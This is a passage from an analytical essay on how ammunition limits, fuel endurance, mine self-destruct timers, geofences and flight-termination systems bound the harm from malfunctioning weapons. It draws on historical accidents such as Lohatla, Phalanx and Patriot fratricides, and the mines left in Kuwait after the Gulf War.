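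The early version has a problem too, because two barrels need about 27 seconds to fire 500 rounds and this gun had already been in action that morning. Lekota's version, with the eighth of a second corrected to about two seconds, fits the injuries better. He said that the victims were all hit from the right and that the injured had lost right hands or right legs, as would happen with a single burst along the line. His version seems more likely, although a minister answering for his own army is not a neutral witness. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, a later minister confirmed that the army had finished its report on the deaths, while an opposition party was still demanding its publication.

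The gun fired 15 to 20 shells by Lekota's count, or hundreds according to the newspapers, and killed or injured 24 people. The toll depended mostly on where people were standing. Because eight crews were in a straight line, a short burst along that line would do about as much harm as a long burst in every direction.

The GDF-005's crew had set it to manual, so it was not working as an autonomous weapon. They had aimed it at a target and clamped the barrel to keep it from moving sideways. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the parts that turn the gun, and ITWeb reported that the army and the police had both ruled out software and negligence. The inquiry also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, and learned that nobody had told South Africa about a pin failure in a similar gun in another country.

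The case still bears on Dawes's contrast between runaway guns and autonomous weapons. This gun had a crew of four, with technicians who had just been working on it, but they could not break the ammunition feed or point the barrels away in time. When a burst lasts two seconds, a person beside the gun can do little more about it than someone watching a screen.

Neither the newspapers nor Lekota said that a person ended the firing. According to the newspapers, it stopped when the magazine was empty. Lekota did not explain why the burst stopped, and by his account there may well have been shells left.

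### Phalanx and Patriot

Phalanx has been in service since about 1980 and has hurt friendly forces several times. In 1983 the frigate USS Antrim shot down a target drone so close that the wreckage hit the ship and killed a civilian instructor. In 1989 the gun on USS El Paso hit a drone and fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, against an incoming Iraqi missile. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri without causing serious harm. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target during an exercise. Both airmen ejected and survived.

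The gun did not come close to emptying its magazine in any of these accidents. Most were not failures of the targeting system in a narrow sense. The gun on El Paso, for example, was firing at the target its crew wanted to hit. The firing stopped because the target had gone. The drones had fallen into the sea, the aircraft had crashed, and the burst at the chaff had ended.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 killed more people. On March 23, a Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing on the battery's radar. The crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. On April 2, another Patriot unit detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None*, the commander ordered the launchers to be ready but not to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and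 launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

By the usual count these were two of the 11 engagements in which Patriot fired during the invasion, or 18 percent. That is a dreadful rate for a weapon meant to shoot at missiles, but the total harm also depends on how often the weapon fires. Patriot killed no more than three allied airmen because it fired in only 11 engagements. A launcher carries four of the older Patriot missiles or 16 of the newer ones, and a battery has several launchers, so there were enough missiles for many more mistakes.

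The Tornado case also weakens the assumption that having a person approve each shot will limit the damage. The crew approved the shot, but they relied on the machine's classification, which had failed. The relevant time in the formula is therefore the time until somebody understands the fault, which can be much longer than the time until somebody presses a button. Ten days passed between the two shootdowns, and Patriot units mistook an aircraft for a missile both times.

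The table sets out what each weapon had left and what ended the harm.

| Case | Ammunition used | Killed | What ended the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDF-005, 2007 (newspapers) | All of it | 9 | The magazine |
| GDF-005, 2007 (Lekota) | 15 to 20 shells | 9 | Unexplained |
| Phalanx, USS Antrim, 1983 | Part of it | 1 | The drone was down |
| Phalanx, USS El Paso, 1989 | Part of it | 1 | The drone was down |
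| Phalanx, USS Jarrett, 1991 | A burst | 0 | The burst ended |
| Phalanx, Yūgiri, 1996 | Part of it | 0 | The aircraft was down |
| Patriot, Tornado, 2003 | Part of it | 2 | No second aircraft came into view |
| Patriot, F/A-18, 2003 | Two missiles | 1 | No second aircraft came into view |

The doubtful version of the Lohatla accident is the only case in which an empty magazine ended the harm. Nobody stopped any of these weapons in the middle of its mistake. In most cases the weapon had no more wrong targets to hit, partly through luck and partly because of where people had placed it. These are a few accidents with older weapons, so they can't show how often ammunition would be the limit in a modern war with hundreds of drones in the air. They do suggest that the small tolls of the past are weak evidence that limited ammunition keeps failures small.

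In a more recent case, people made every decision. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another, which escaped. Both airmen from the first jet survived. The cruiser has 122 missile launch cells, so here too the harm ended for reasons other than a lack of ammunition.

### Weapons with no magazine

A laser weapon can fire for as long as it has electricity. On a ship or at a base, the electricity comes from a generator whose fuel may last for days. Ammunition therefore doesn't limit the harm, which depends on the number of wrong targets in reach and the time until somebody stops the weapon.

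Suppose a laser needs five seconds to burn through a drone and turn to the next. A supervisor who stops it after 30 seconds limits it to six wrong targets. If nobody notices for ten minutes, the laser can attack 120, if there are that many. A Phalanx that fires 100 rounds at each target would run out of ammunition after 15 targets.

Lasers have physical limits of their own. They heat up and need time to cool, and smaller ones run on batteries that a generator slowly recharges. If the batteries hold enough for 20 shots and the generator adds one more every 30 seconds, the laser can make 20 mistakes quickly and then two a minute. The batteries slow the weapon but don't stop it for good. A laser also needs a clear line of sight, which clouds, dust or a hill will block. Its beam drops no shells on the people below, so a wrong shot may do less harm than a burst from a Phalanx, but a beam that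 misses keeps going and can dazzle a distant pilot.

The harm is harder to calculate for high-power microwave weapons, because one pulse upsets the electronics of everything in a wide cone. Epirus, an American manufacturer, says that one pulse from its Leonidas system brought down 49 drones in a demonstration in August 2025. Any friendly drones in the cone would have come down too. Because one shot can hit so many things, neither a low rate of fire nor a quick supervisor offers much protection.

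Few such weapons had reached the field by early 2026. Israel's defence ministry delivered the first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts, to its forces at the end of December 2025. The US Navy had its HELIOS laser on one destroyer, USS Preble, and the US Army had tested small numbers of prototype laser and microwave weapons. Britain planned to put its DragonFire laser on a destroyer by 2027. These systems mainly defend against drones and missiles, and most have operators who can switch them off.

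In February 2026 the US military used a laser near the Mexican border in Texas to shoot down a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to members of Congress. Nobody was hurt. People were operating the laser, and they misidentified the drone. Giving a weapon more shots does not prevent that kind of human error.

Automatic reloading can also remove the limit, but most automatic reloading systems do not. Many naval guns and tanks have a mechanism that moves shells from a store on board into the barrel, as the GDF-005 did. This only lets the weapon fire the full store without a pause, so magazine depth should count every round on board. At Lohatla that was about 500 rounds, if the newspaper reports were correct.

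The ammunition a weapon carries no longer limits the harm it can do if a machine can bring it more. Suppose a base had 10,000 rounds in a bunker and a robot that could refill a runaway Phalanx in five minutes. The gun would fire 1,550 rounds in its first 21 seconds, then stop for five minutes while the robot reloaded it. It would have fired 3,100 rounds after ten minutes and all 10,000 after a little over half an hour.

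Each five-minute pause to reload would give the crew far longer to react than the 21 seconds of firing. A robot that reloaded faster would take that time away. At present sailors reload Phalanx by hand, and armed ground robots also need soldiers to reload them. Warships generally have to return to harbour to refill their missile launch cells, although the US Navy tested a way to do it at sea in October 2024. People do the work in that method too, so a crew could withhold the reload.

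## How far can a stray weapon get before its fuel or battery runs out?

Fuel or battery power limits how far a failing weapon can travel and how long it can threaten targets, while its magazine limits how many it can attack. The fuel or battery limit is firm for aircraft and missiles, which come down when they run out of power. A mine uses no fuel, so engineers have to add a device that destroys or disables it after a set time, and the record of mines is the best evidence of how well such devices work.

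### Distance and area

A weapon that flies at v kilometres an hour and has fuel for t hours can get at most v × t kilometres from its launch point. If it can turn in any direction, a wrong target could be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers π × (v × t)² square kilometres. Doubling the flight time doubles the distance and makes the area four times as large. A stray drone that never turns for home can get twice as far out as its operators planned, and so can reach four times the area.

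The Harpy, the loitering munition in Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons, stays in the air about 33 times as long as the HARM missile. The Harpy's speed is usually given as about 185 kilometres an hour, while published figures give the HARM's only as more than about 1,200. At those speeds, the Harpy gets about five times as far, and the area it can reach is about 26 times as large.

The Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2, flies at about the same speed as the Harpy but for much longer. Estimates of its range run from about 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres. The area it could reach grows with the square of its range, so the highest estimate gives an area more than six times as large as the lowest. The table assumes 2,000 kilometres.

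| Weapon | Time in the air | Speed | Greatest distance | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 1,200 km/h or more | 90 km | 25,000 km² |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 185 km/h | 460 km | 665,000 km² |
| Shahed-136 | 11 hours | 185 km/h | 2,000 km | 12.6 million km² |

A Harpy can reach any point in a circle somewhat larger than France, and a Shahed can reach any point in a circle larger than Europe. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates that their operators enter before launch, so they are not autonomous weapons, but they do stray. In September 2024 one crossed Belarus and crashed in Latvia with its explosive still on board.

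The circle is far larger than the area that one weapon could search. A seeker detects targets only in a strip along the weapon's path, and the strip's area grows in proportion to flight time, while the circle's grows with the square of flight time. If both the HARM and the Harpy can detect radars up to 10 kilometres to either side, the Harpy sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide and 460 long, or 9,200 square kilometres, which is less than 2 percent of its circle. The HARM sweeps 1,800 square kilometres. If friendly radars are scattered at random, averaging one per 10,000 square kilometres, the chance that at least one lies in the strip is about 60 percent for the Harpy and 16 percent for the HARM.

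With these invented numbers, the Harpy is almost four times as likely as the HARM to find a wrong target. A real HARM would be less likely to find one than assumed here, because its field of view is narrow.

The strip that a single failing weapon flies over determines how many wrong targets it is likely to meet. The circle it could reach covers everyone who might be in danger, because nobody knows in advance where the strip will run. If operators lose track of a stray Harpy, every friendly radar within 460 kilometres may be at risk, although the Harpy can destroy only one of them.

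Long flights also leave time for the situation on the ground to change. Little can happen in the four and a half minutes after a HARM launches, but in 11 hours a front line can move, a ceasefire can begin, or a friendly unit can arrive in an area that was full of enemy radars when the weapon took off. The weapon may then attack the wrong people even if its software has no fault.

The fully autonomous drone that Scharre imagined would stay up for 8 to 24 hours and might roam thousands of miles. He points out that commanders could send such a drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting began, because it can return. They would not do that with a Harpy, which cannot return. Long endurance therefore makes it more likely that an armed machine will be in the air when nobody intends to attack anything.

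### Two aircraft that flew on without a pilot

Two accidents show how a flight can end when fuel is the only limit left. Neither aircraft was an autonomous weapon or carried anything it could fire.

On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched a Hellcat, a propeller-driven Second World War fighter, from Point Mugu on the southern California coast. The Navy had converted it to radio control for use as a target in missile tests over the Pacific. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*, it took off at 11:34 a.m., stopped responding to its controllers and turned towards Los Angeles. The transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft had probably failed.

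Two Scorpion jets went up to shoot it down. They fired 208 unguided rockets, and every one missed. The rockets started brush fires in the hills north of Los Angeles that burned more than 1,000 acres. The historian Peter Merlin, in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, says that they also set fire to several oil sumps and that the flames at one point threatened an explosives plant. In Palmdale, a fragment came through the front window of a house where a woman was at home with her six-year-old son, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and landed in a cupboard. Another rocket hit the road in front of a car and burst one of its tyres, but the two people inside were unhurt.

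The Hellcat flew on until its fuel ran out. It cut through some power lines and broke up in the desert east of Palmdale's airport.

Nearly all the damage that day came from the attempt to stop the drone. The Air Force would have done better to leave it alone, but the pilots could not have known that it would come down in the desert, and it had already turned towards Los Angeles twice.

In 1989 NATO pilots left a stray Soviet MiG-23 fighter alone, and somebody died. Its pilot had ejected on July 4, soon after taking off near Kołobrzeg in Poland, because the engine seemed to be failing. The engine recovered, and the empty aircraft climbed away to the west, held steady by its stabilisation system. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), NATO's air defences detected it before it reached NATO airspace, and two American F-15s went up to intercept it. Their pilots saw that the MiG had no canopy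 and no pilot.

The Aviationist's *Soesterberg we have a problem* (2012) reports that the MiG was unarmed and climbed to 39,500 feet with the F-15s beside it until it ran out of fuel. It seemed to be heading first for the French city of Lille and then for an empty field, so shooting it down seemed unnecessary. It hit a farm near Kortrijk in Belgium and killed a young man. The RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1989* also records one death.

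Accounts differ on how far the MiG flew. *Mikojan i Guriewicz MiG-23 from Bagicz. 1989*, a detailed reconstruction on an aviation history site, gives a flight time of 69 minutes and 36 seconds until the fuel ran out, and a speed of 800 to 900 kilometres an hour. At that speed the aircraft would have covered 930 to 1,040 kilometres before it began to glide, or somewhat less if the climb was slower. The site gives a total of nearly 1,100 kilometres. A West German air force spokesman said at the time that the take-off point was more than 625 miles (about 1,000 kilometres) away. The straight-line distance from Kołobrzeg to Kortrijk is only about 920 kilometres, so the higher figures may be a little too high.

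The MiG flew nearly straight, so it endangered only the people under one line across northern Europe. If a fault had made it turn at random, it could have come down almost anywhere within about 900 kilometres of Kołobrzeg, an area of 2.5 million square kilometres, or roughly a quarter the area of Europe.

Running out of fuel ended the MiG's flight but also caused the crash that killed the man. A jet fighter of about ten tonnes is dangerous even without munitions. A limited fuel supply therefore does less to reduce the harm from a large aircraft than from a small drone, which usually does little damage when it falls. An armed, autonomous aircraft could also have used its weapons during the 70 minutes before its tank was empty.

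### Mines and the one-hour rule

A simple contact mine can stay dangerous for decades, because the person or ship that touches it supplies the force that sets it off. Governments have tried since 1907 to limit how long mines remain dangerous.

The oldest rule is in *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), which forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

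Fuel starts to run down at launch, but the Hague rule's one-hour limit starts when control ends, so it directly limits how long an uncontrolled weapon can do harm. A loose mine on a two-knot current drifts about 3.7 kilometres in an hour. If its disarming device works, it can hit a ship only within that distance of where its owner lost control of it. If the device fails, the mine could be more than 600 kilometres away after a week.

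The convention was much weaker than its one-hour rule suggests. Countries that did not yet have such mines only promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the convention applied in a war only if every country fighting in it had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetism or noise. The article still finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. But because the convention has never fully applied in a war, it provides little evidence of how well a one-hour device would work.

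### A timer and a battery

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons, limits how long anti-personnel land mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets can stay active. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

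If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the protocol allows 1,000 to remain active after 30 days and 10 after 120 days.

In the first stage, self-destruction, a timer blows up the mine. This is an imposed limit, because it fails if the timer or the detonator fails. The back-up is self-deactivation, which the protocol defines as the irreversible exhaustion of a component that the mine needs, such as a battery. This is close to a physical limit, because a mine that needs electricity to explode stops working when its battery is flat, even if the timer has failed.

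The protocol sets a looser standard for the timer than for the battery, and the more timers fail, the more reliably the batteries must run down. If 1,000 timers fail, the most the protocol allows, at least 990 of those mines, or 99 percent, must have lost power by day 120. If only 200 fail, up to 10 of those mines, or 5 percent, can still have power.

The protocol bans self-deactivating mines from carrying an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine, if that device could still work after the mine has stopped working. Otherwise, a mine with a flat battery could still kill the person who came to clear it.

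The percentages apply only to how makers design and build the mines, and the protocol sets no number of duds at which an army has broken the rule on a battlefield. For scattered mines aimed at vehicles, it requires self-destruction or a similar device only "to the extent feasible". It also let countries delay the requirements for older mines by up to nine years. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, although Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it.

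### The mines that stayed in Kuwait

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all from aircraft. The timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense claimed that 99.99 percent of the mines destroyed themselves as intended, and that the batteries of the rest ran down within 120 days with a reliability of more than 99.999 percent.

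At that rate, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed to self-destruct, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977 such mines.

The company's count has at least one serious problem. It includes 746 RAAM artillery-fired anti-tank mines, but the Pentagon says its forces fired only 432. In its reply to a draft of the GAO report, the Department of Defense (2002) complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation, and suggested that the company had misidentified some of what it found. GAO answered that the Pentagon had offered no figures of its own, and that the Pentagon's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the company's records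 thorough and accurate.

The claimed failure rate is too low, whatever explains the discrepancy over RAAM. If the company got every artillery-fired mine wrong, 1,046 of the air-dropped type, called Gator, would still remain. That is 0.9 percent of the 116,770 Gators that American aircraft dropped, or about 90 times the claimed rate, and it counts mines from only one sector.

The true rate may have been higher, because GAO could not get counts for the other six sectors or for Iraq. If each of the other sectors had as many failed mines as this one, Kuwait would have had about 13,800, nearly 12 percent of those used. But aircraft presumably did not spread the mines evenly, so this is only a guess at how high the number could have been. A 1998 Army field manual gives a failure rate of 2 to 5 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,900 of the 118,000 mines. That fits what the company found much better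 than the Pentagon's 0.01 percent does.

The Pentagon based its claim on 14 years of proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines, none of which remained live. Conditions in Kuwait were harsher, and Army manuals warn that these mines become less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard ground. Later tests also found more failures. A July 2000 Army study measured a dud rate for RAAM of more than 7 percent with a short timer and more than 10 percent with a long one. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a dud that could still explode. Many of the others had never armed.

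It is less clear how well the batteries worked. Staff at the clearance company said they still treated the failed mines as hazardous. They also believed some Gators had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, long after every battery should have run down. The company's experts thought the desert heat might have set them off. If so, the batteries may have worked as designed, since a flat battery stops a mine from working as a mine but leaves the explosive inside.

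Even a working timer protects only people who know when and where it started. An Army report after the war said that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that American units later manoeuvred in those minefields without knowing it.

Nobody knows how many people the leftover American mines hurt. US records list no American casualties from American mines, but the type of mine or munition is unknown or misidentified for 142 casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Munitions Take Toll in Kuwait* reported a Health Ministry figure of 1,420 people killed or wounded by mines and ammunition in Kuwait between March and December 1991. That figure covers leftover munitions of every kind, and the American mines were a small part of the problem. One clearance company destroyed about 350,000 land mines in its sector, including some from Iraqi ammunition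 stocks.

The timers were worth having, since they removed most of the American mines even if the failure rate was 12 percent. But the Pentagon's estimate of that rate was too low by a factor of about 100. Loitering munitions also use timers and other devices to end a flight that has gone wrong, and failure rates measured on a test range may be just as unreliable a guide to how those devices perform in war.

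### Designs that stretch endurance

In the war in Ukraine, pilots on both sides have used small attack drones almost as mines. They land a drone beside a road, stop its motors and wait for a vehicle to pass.

Suppose such a drone has a battery of 180 watt-hours and needs 540 watts to fly, so it can stay in the air for 20 minutes. If it lands and saves half its battery for the attack, the other 90 watt-hours can run its camera and radio, which together use five watts, for 18 hours. The drone is then dangerous for about 54 times as long, but it can fly only half as far in total. A small solar panel could keep it waiting for weeks.

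In most of these ambushes, a person still decides when to attack. If software made that decision, the drone would be an autonomous weapon with many of the problems of a minefield. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon that stops obeying commands to a "mad guard dog". Crediting John Borrie of UNIDIR, he warns of "accidental mining", in which such weapons make an area unsafe for their own side even if they never attack anyone.

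Solar aircraft can stay up for months. In 2022 Airbus's Zephyr, an unarmed aircraft that flies in the stratosphere, stayed in the air for 64 days before it crashed in Arizona. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so an aircraft that averaged only 40 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within three weeks. Staying up longer would not increase the area it could reach. But the Zephyr has to be extremely light to stay up on sunlight and can carry only a few kilograms, so an armed aircraft of this kind could drop very little.

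Large uncrewed submarines can carry far more. Boeing gives a range of 6,500 nautical miles, about 12,000 kilometres, for the design behind the Orca, which it is building for the US Navy to lay mines and perform other tasks. At three knots the trip would take about 90 days. A stray submarine at that speed covers about 130 kilometres a day and needs a week to get as far as the MiG flew in 70 minutes. Its owners would have much longer to respond, but finding it would be hard. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so an order to stop might not reach the submarine until it next came near the surface.

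Russia is developing two weapons that would have almost no fuel limit, a cruise missile called Burevestnik and a torpedo called Poseidon, each powered by a small nuclear reactor. In October 2025 the Russian military said that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, though no independent source has confirmed the distance. President Putin announced a test of Poseidon a few days later. Neither weapon is known to choose its own targets. Each is meant to carry a nuclear warhead, so carrying only one would do little to limit the harm if either weapon went astray. The reactor is also dangerous. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed at least five Russian specialists, and American officials believe they were recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed.

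## Does a geofence hold when the weapon itself is failing?

On a full tank, a Harpy could come down anywhere in a circle of about 665,000 square kilometres. Suppose its operators set a geofence with a radius of 20 kilometres, enclosing about 1,260 square kilometres. If the fence holds, a failing Harpy can do harm in less than 0.2 percent of the area its fuel would let it reach. If friendly radars are scattered at one per 10,000 square kilometres, as in the earlier example, there is about a 12 percent chance that at least one lies inside the fence.

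A geofence can greatly reduce risk, but it is an imposed limit, so it depends on equipment that may itself be faulty.

### How the fence works

A geofence works in four steps:

1. Before launch, operators load the boundary, usually as the corner points of a shape on a map.
2. In flight, the weapon estimates its position from satellite signals, inertial sensors or both.
3. Software compares that position with the boundary and predicts whether the weapon is about to cross it.
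4. If it is, the weapon takes a set action, such as turning back, holding fire, landing or destroying itself.

The weapon has to act before it reaches the line, because it can't stop at once. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe Safeguard, a geofencing device that NASA engineers built for civilian drones, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. Safeguard calculates the farthest the drone could travel after its motors stop, and signals for a shutdown when the drone is that close to the boundary. It gives a warning somewhat earlier, while the drone still has room to turn. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 30 metres a second at a height of 120 metres would fall for about five seconds and land nearly 150 metres further on, so its motors must stop at least 150 metres inside the line. A winged weapon needs much more room, because it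 can glide.

A boundary on movement does not limit where munitions land. If a drone stays inside a circle with a 20-kilometre radius but carries missiles that fly eight kilometres, it can hit targets up to 28 kilometres from the centre, which nearly doubles the area at risk. A boundary on firing has to test the target's position, which the weapon calculates from its own position and the target's direction and distance. Each of these measurements can add error. An error of one degree in direction misplaces a target five kilometres away by about 87 metres, enough to put it in the next street. For a one-way weapon such as the Harpy, the two boundaries are almost the same because the weapon itself flies into the target.

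Each preset action has drawbacks. A weapon that turns back carries its munitions, and any fault, towards its own side. One that lands may leave a live warhead for somebody to find, and one that destroys itself drops wreckage on whatever is below. Holding fire is usually the safest, but a one-way weapon must still come down somewhere.

### When the position is wrong

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. The receiver then cannot calculate a position, so the software can at least detect the problem and switch to inertial sensors or take a safe action.

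Spoofing is worse for a geofence, because false signals give the receiver a position that looks valid. A weapon can then cross the actual boundary while its calculated position stays inside the fence. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that slow, careful spoofing can resemble the ordinary drift of satellite positions, so monitors that look for large errors may miss it.

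Spoofing can also trigger a geofence when the weapon is not in a forbidden area. In 2016 people near the Kremlin found that their phones placed them at Vnukovo airport, roughly 30 kilometres away. Analysts suspected that the aim was to ground commercial drones, many of which have geofences around airports. If a weapon landed or destroyed itself whenever it seemed to be in a forbidden place, an enemy could easily stop it by spoofing, so military designers have a reason to make their fences less strict.

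Inertial sensors receive no outside signals, so nobody can jam or spoof them from a distance. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and software adds these up from a known starting point to estimate position. The errors also add up, and without outside corrections they grow without limit, as Wheeler, Chamoun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters*. The textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology* gives one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour as a typical rate for systems like those in commercial aircraft.

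An aircraft flying level round the globe has to tip its nose down by one degree every 60 nautical miles, so a gyroscope error of a sixtieth of a degree makes its calculated position wrong by one nautical mile. To keep the position error below one nautical mile an hour, the gyroscope can drift by no more than about a sixtieth of a degree an hour.

At that rate, a Harpy that flew its full two and a half hours without satellite signals would be about 4.6 kilometres from its calculated position. To be sure it stayed within 20 kilometres of the centre, the operators would have to program a smaller circle. The table shows how much of the original area would remain. The flight times are those of the HARM, the Harpy and the Shahed-136, but the drift is the textbook rate, not one measured for any of them.

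| Flight without satellite signals | Drift | Share of the 20 km circle still usable |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | 0.14 km | 99% |
| 2.5 hours | 4.6 km | 59% |
| 11 hours | 20.4 km | None |

Operators who want to use the whole area will be tempted to leave out the margin. On an 11-hour flight, inertial sensors alone could not keep a weapon inside a fence of this size.

Cheap drones would drift much further on inertial sensors alone, and most one-way attack drones would probably exceed one nautical mile an hour. VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?*, a manufacturer's primer, gives typical gyroscope errors of 0.01 degrees an hour for navigation-grade sensors, 1 degree for tactical ones and 100 degrees for consumer ones. At 60 nautical miles to a degree, a drone with the tactical sensor would be about 111 kilometres off after an hour, more than half the distance a Harpy flies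 in that time. Drones correct some of this error with a compass, an airspeed sensor or a camera that compares the ground with a stored map.

### When the boundary is wrong

A weapon that navigates perfectly will still go wrong if somebody has loaded the wrong boundary. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the building the planners had targeted, but the planners believed it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

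Errors in other stored data can do the same. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction and flew over the nearby town of Kourou, as the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan recounts in Aerospace America. Investigators found that the rocket's inertial sensors were set to the usual alignment of 90 degrees instead of the 70 degrees this mission needed.

Dill and colleagues applied the standards for airliners' navigation data to Safeguard's boundaries, to ensure that the data were accurate and unaltered. This catches typing errors and corrupted files, but it would not catch a boundary that was correct at launch and out of date by the time the weapon arrived.

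### When the fence runs on the faulty computer

Most geofences on small drones are part of the autopilot. According to Dill and colleagues, they share its sensors, processor and operating system, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too, and nobody knows how reliable existing geofences are. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, describe the same arrangement and argue for a separate geofence.

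Whether a geofence can contain a failure depends on where the fault is. If a weapon's target recognition goes wrong but its navigation still works, the fence should hold. This is an important case in favor of geofences, because a weapon that flies well but picks the wrong targets does the most harm. If the fault is in the navigation, or it freezes the computer that runs the whole weapon, the fence fails too.

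In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. A software fault had disabled the program that should have brought it home when the radio link failed. Operators regained control after about half an hour.

A Shadow surveillance drone went much further in 2017. It took off from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona, lost contact with its Army operators and came down near Bergen Peak in Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres away. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, uses the flight as an example of a failure to contain a drone. The Shadow's usual range figure of about 125 kilometres is how far its radio link reaches, not how far it can fly on its fuel. Neither aircraft attacked anything or hurt anybody.

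### Safeguards outside the weapon's computer

The simplest safeguard is a steel stop on a gun mount that keeps the barrel from swinging past a set angle. Because the limit is physical, a stop that leaves the gun a 60-degree arc rules out five-sixths of all directions, whatever the software does. It does not limit how far the shells fly inside that arc, and it turns with any ship or vehicle that carries the gun, so it works best on a weapon that stays in one place. Steel can also break, and the clamp on the gun at Lohatla did not stop it from swinging.

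Safeguard applies the same idea to a drone. It is a separate box with its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, which is not easy with a commercial autopilot. NASA (2020) describes later tests that included deliberate shutdowns of two vehicles. The box does not share the drone's computer, but its own sensors only partly protect it from position errors, because a spoofer strong enough to fool the drone's satellite receiver may fool the box's too.

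American test ranges have long used a separate device of this kind on missiles, called a flight-termination system. It can cut the engine, break open the fuel tanks or force the control surfaces over so that the vehicle cannot glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires it to work independently of the vehicle's other systems, have no single point of failure and be irreversible once triggered. Its predicted reliability must be at least 0.999, with 95 percent confidence.

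To demonstrate 0.999 reliability by trials alone, engineers would need nearly 3,000 successes in a row. The standard doesn't require this. Designers can meet the requirement by following the standard's rules, testing the components and checking the whole system before flight. Tests also overstated how reliable the self-destructing mines in Kuwait would be, so 0.999 is perhaps better understood as a design target than as a measured result.

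Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2025) discuss another weakness of the systems that test ranges use for missiles in *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*. Most depend on a direct radio path from the ground, and radio links become unreliable beyond about 40 to 60 kilometres. The HARM missile has a test module of this type but can fly about 90 kilometres. Agte and colleagues want missiles to carry their own termination units, as many space rockets now do. Such a unit uses its own sensors and processors to compare the missile's position with a geofence stored on board.

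An onboard unit also reacts faster than a person. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide to destroy a rocket, while an onboard unit takes milliseconds. A missile flying at 1,200 kilometres an hour covers 1.0 to 1.7 kilometres in three to five seconds.

Even when a system quickly decides to destroy a failing vehicle, the vehicle may take time to break up. In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship began to tumble a few minutes into its first full test flight. Its onboard system ordered it to self-destruct and, according to the company, all the detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds. Elon Musk said that the charges had taken far too long to rupture the tanks and that the explosive cord needed to be much longer. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but with a similar delay soon after lift-off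 the rocket could have reached people on the ground.

People can also decide not to use the system. A Chinese Long March 3B went off course seconds after launch in February 1996 and crashed near a village. The official death toll was six, but independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the Chinese chose not to destroy the rocket because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

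Weapons in combat generally fly without the termination system used on test ranges. The system adds weight and cost, and an enemy could attack the receiver that destroys the weapon on command. Autonomous weapons in combat would therefore mostly lack the best-tested safeguard against a stray missile.

### Strike drones that strayed in 2025 and 2026

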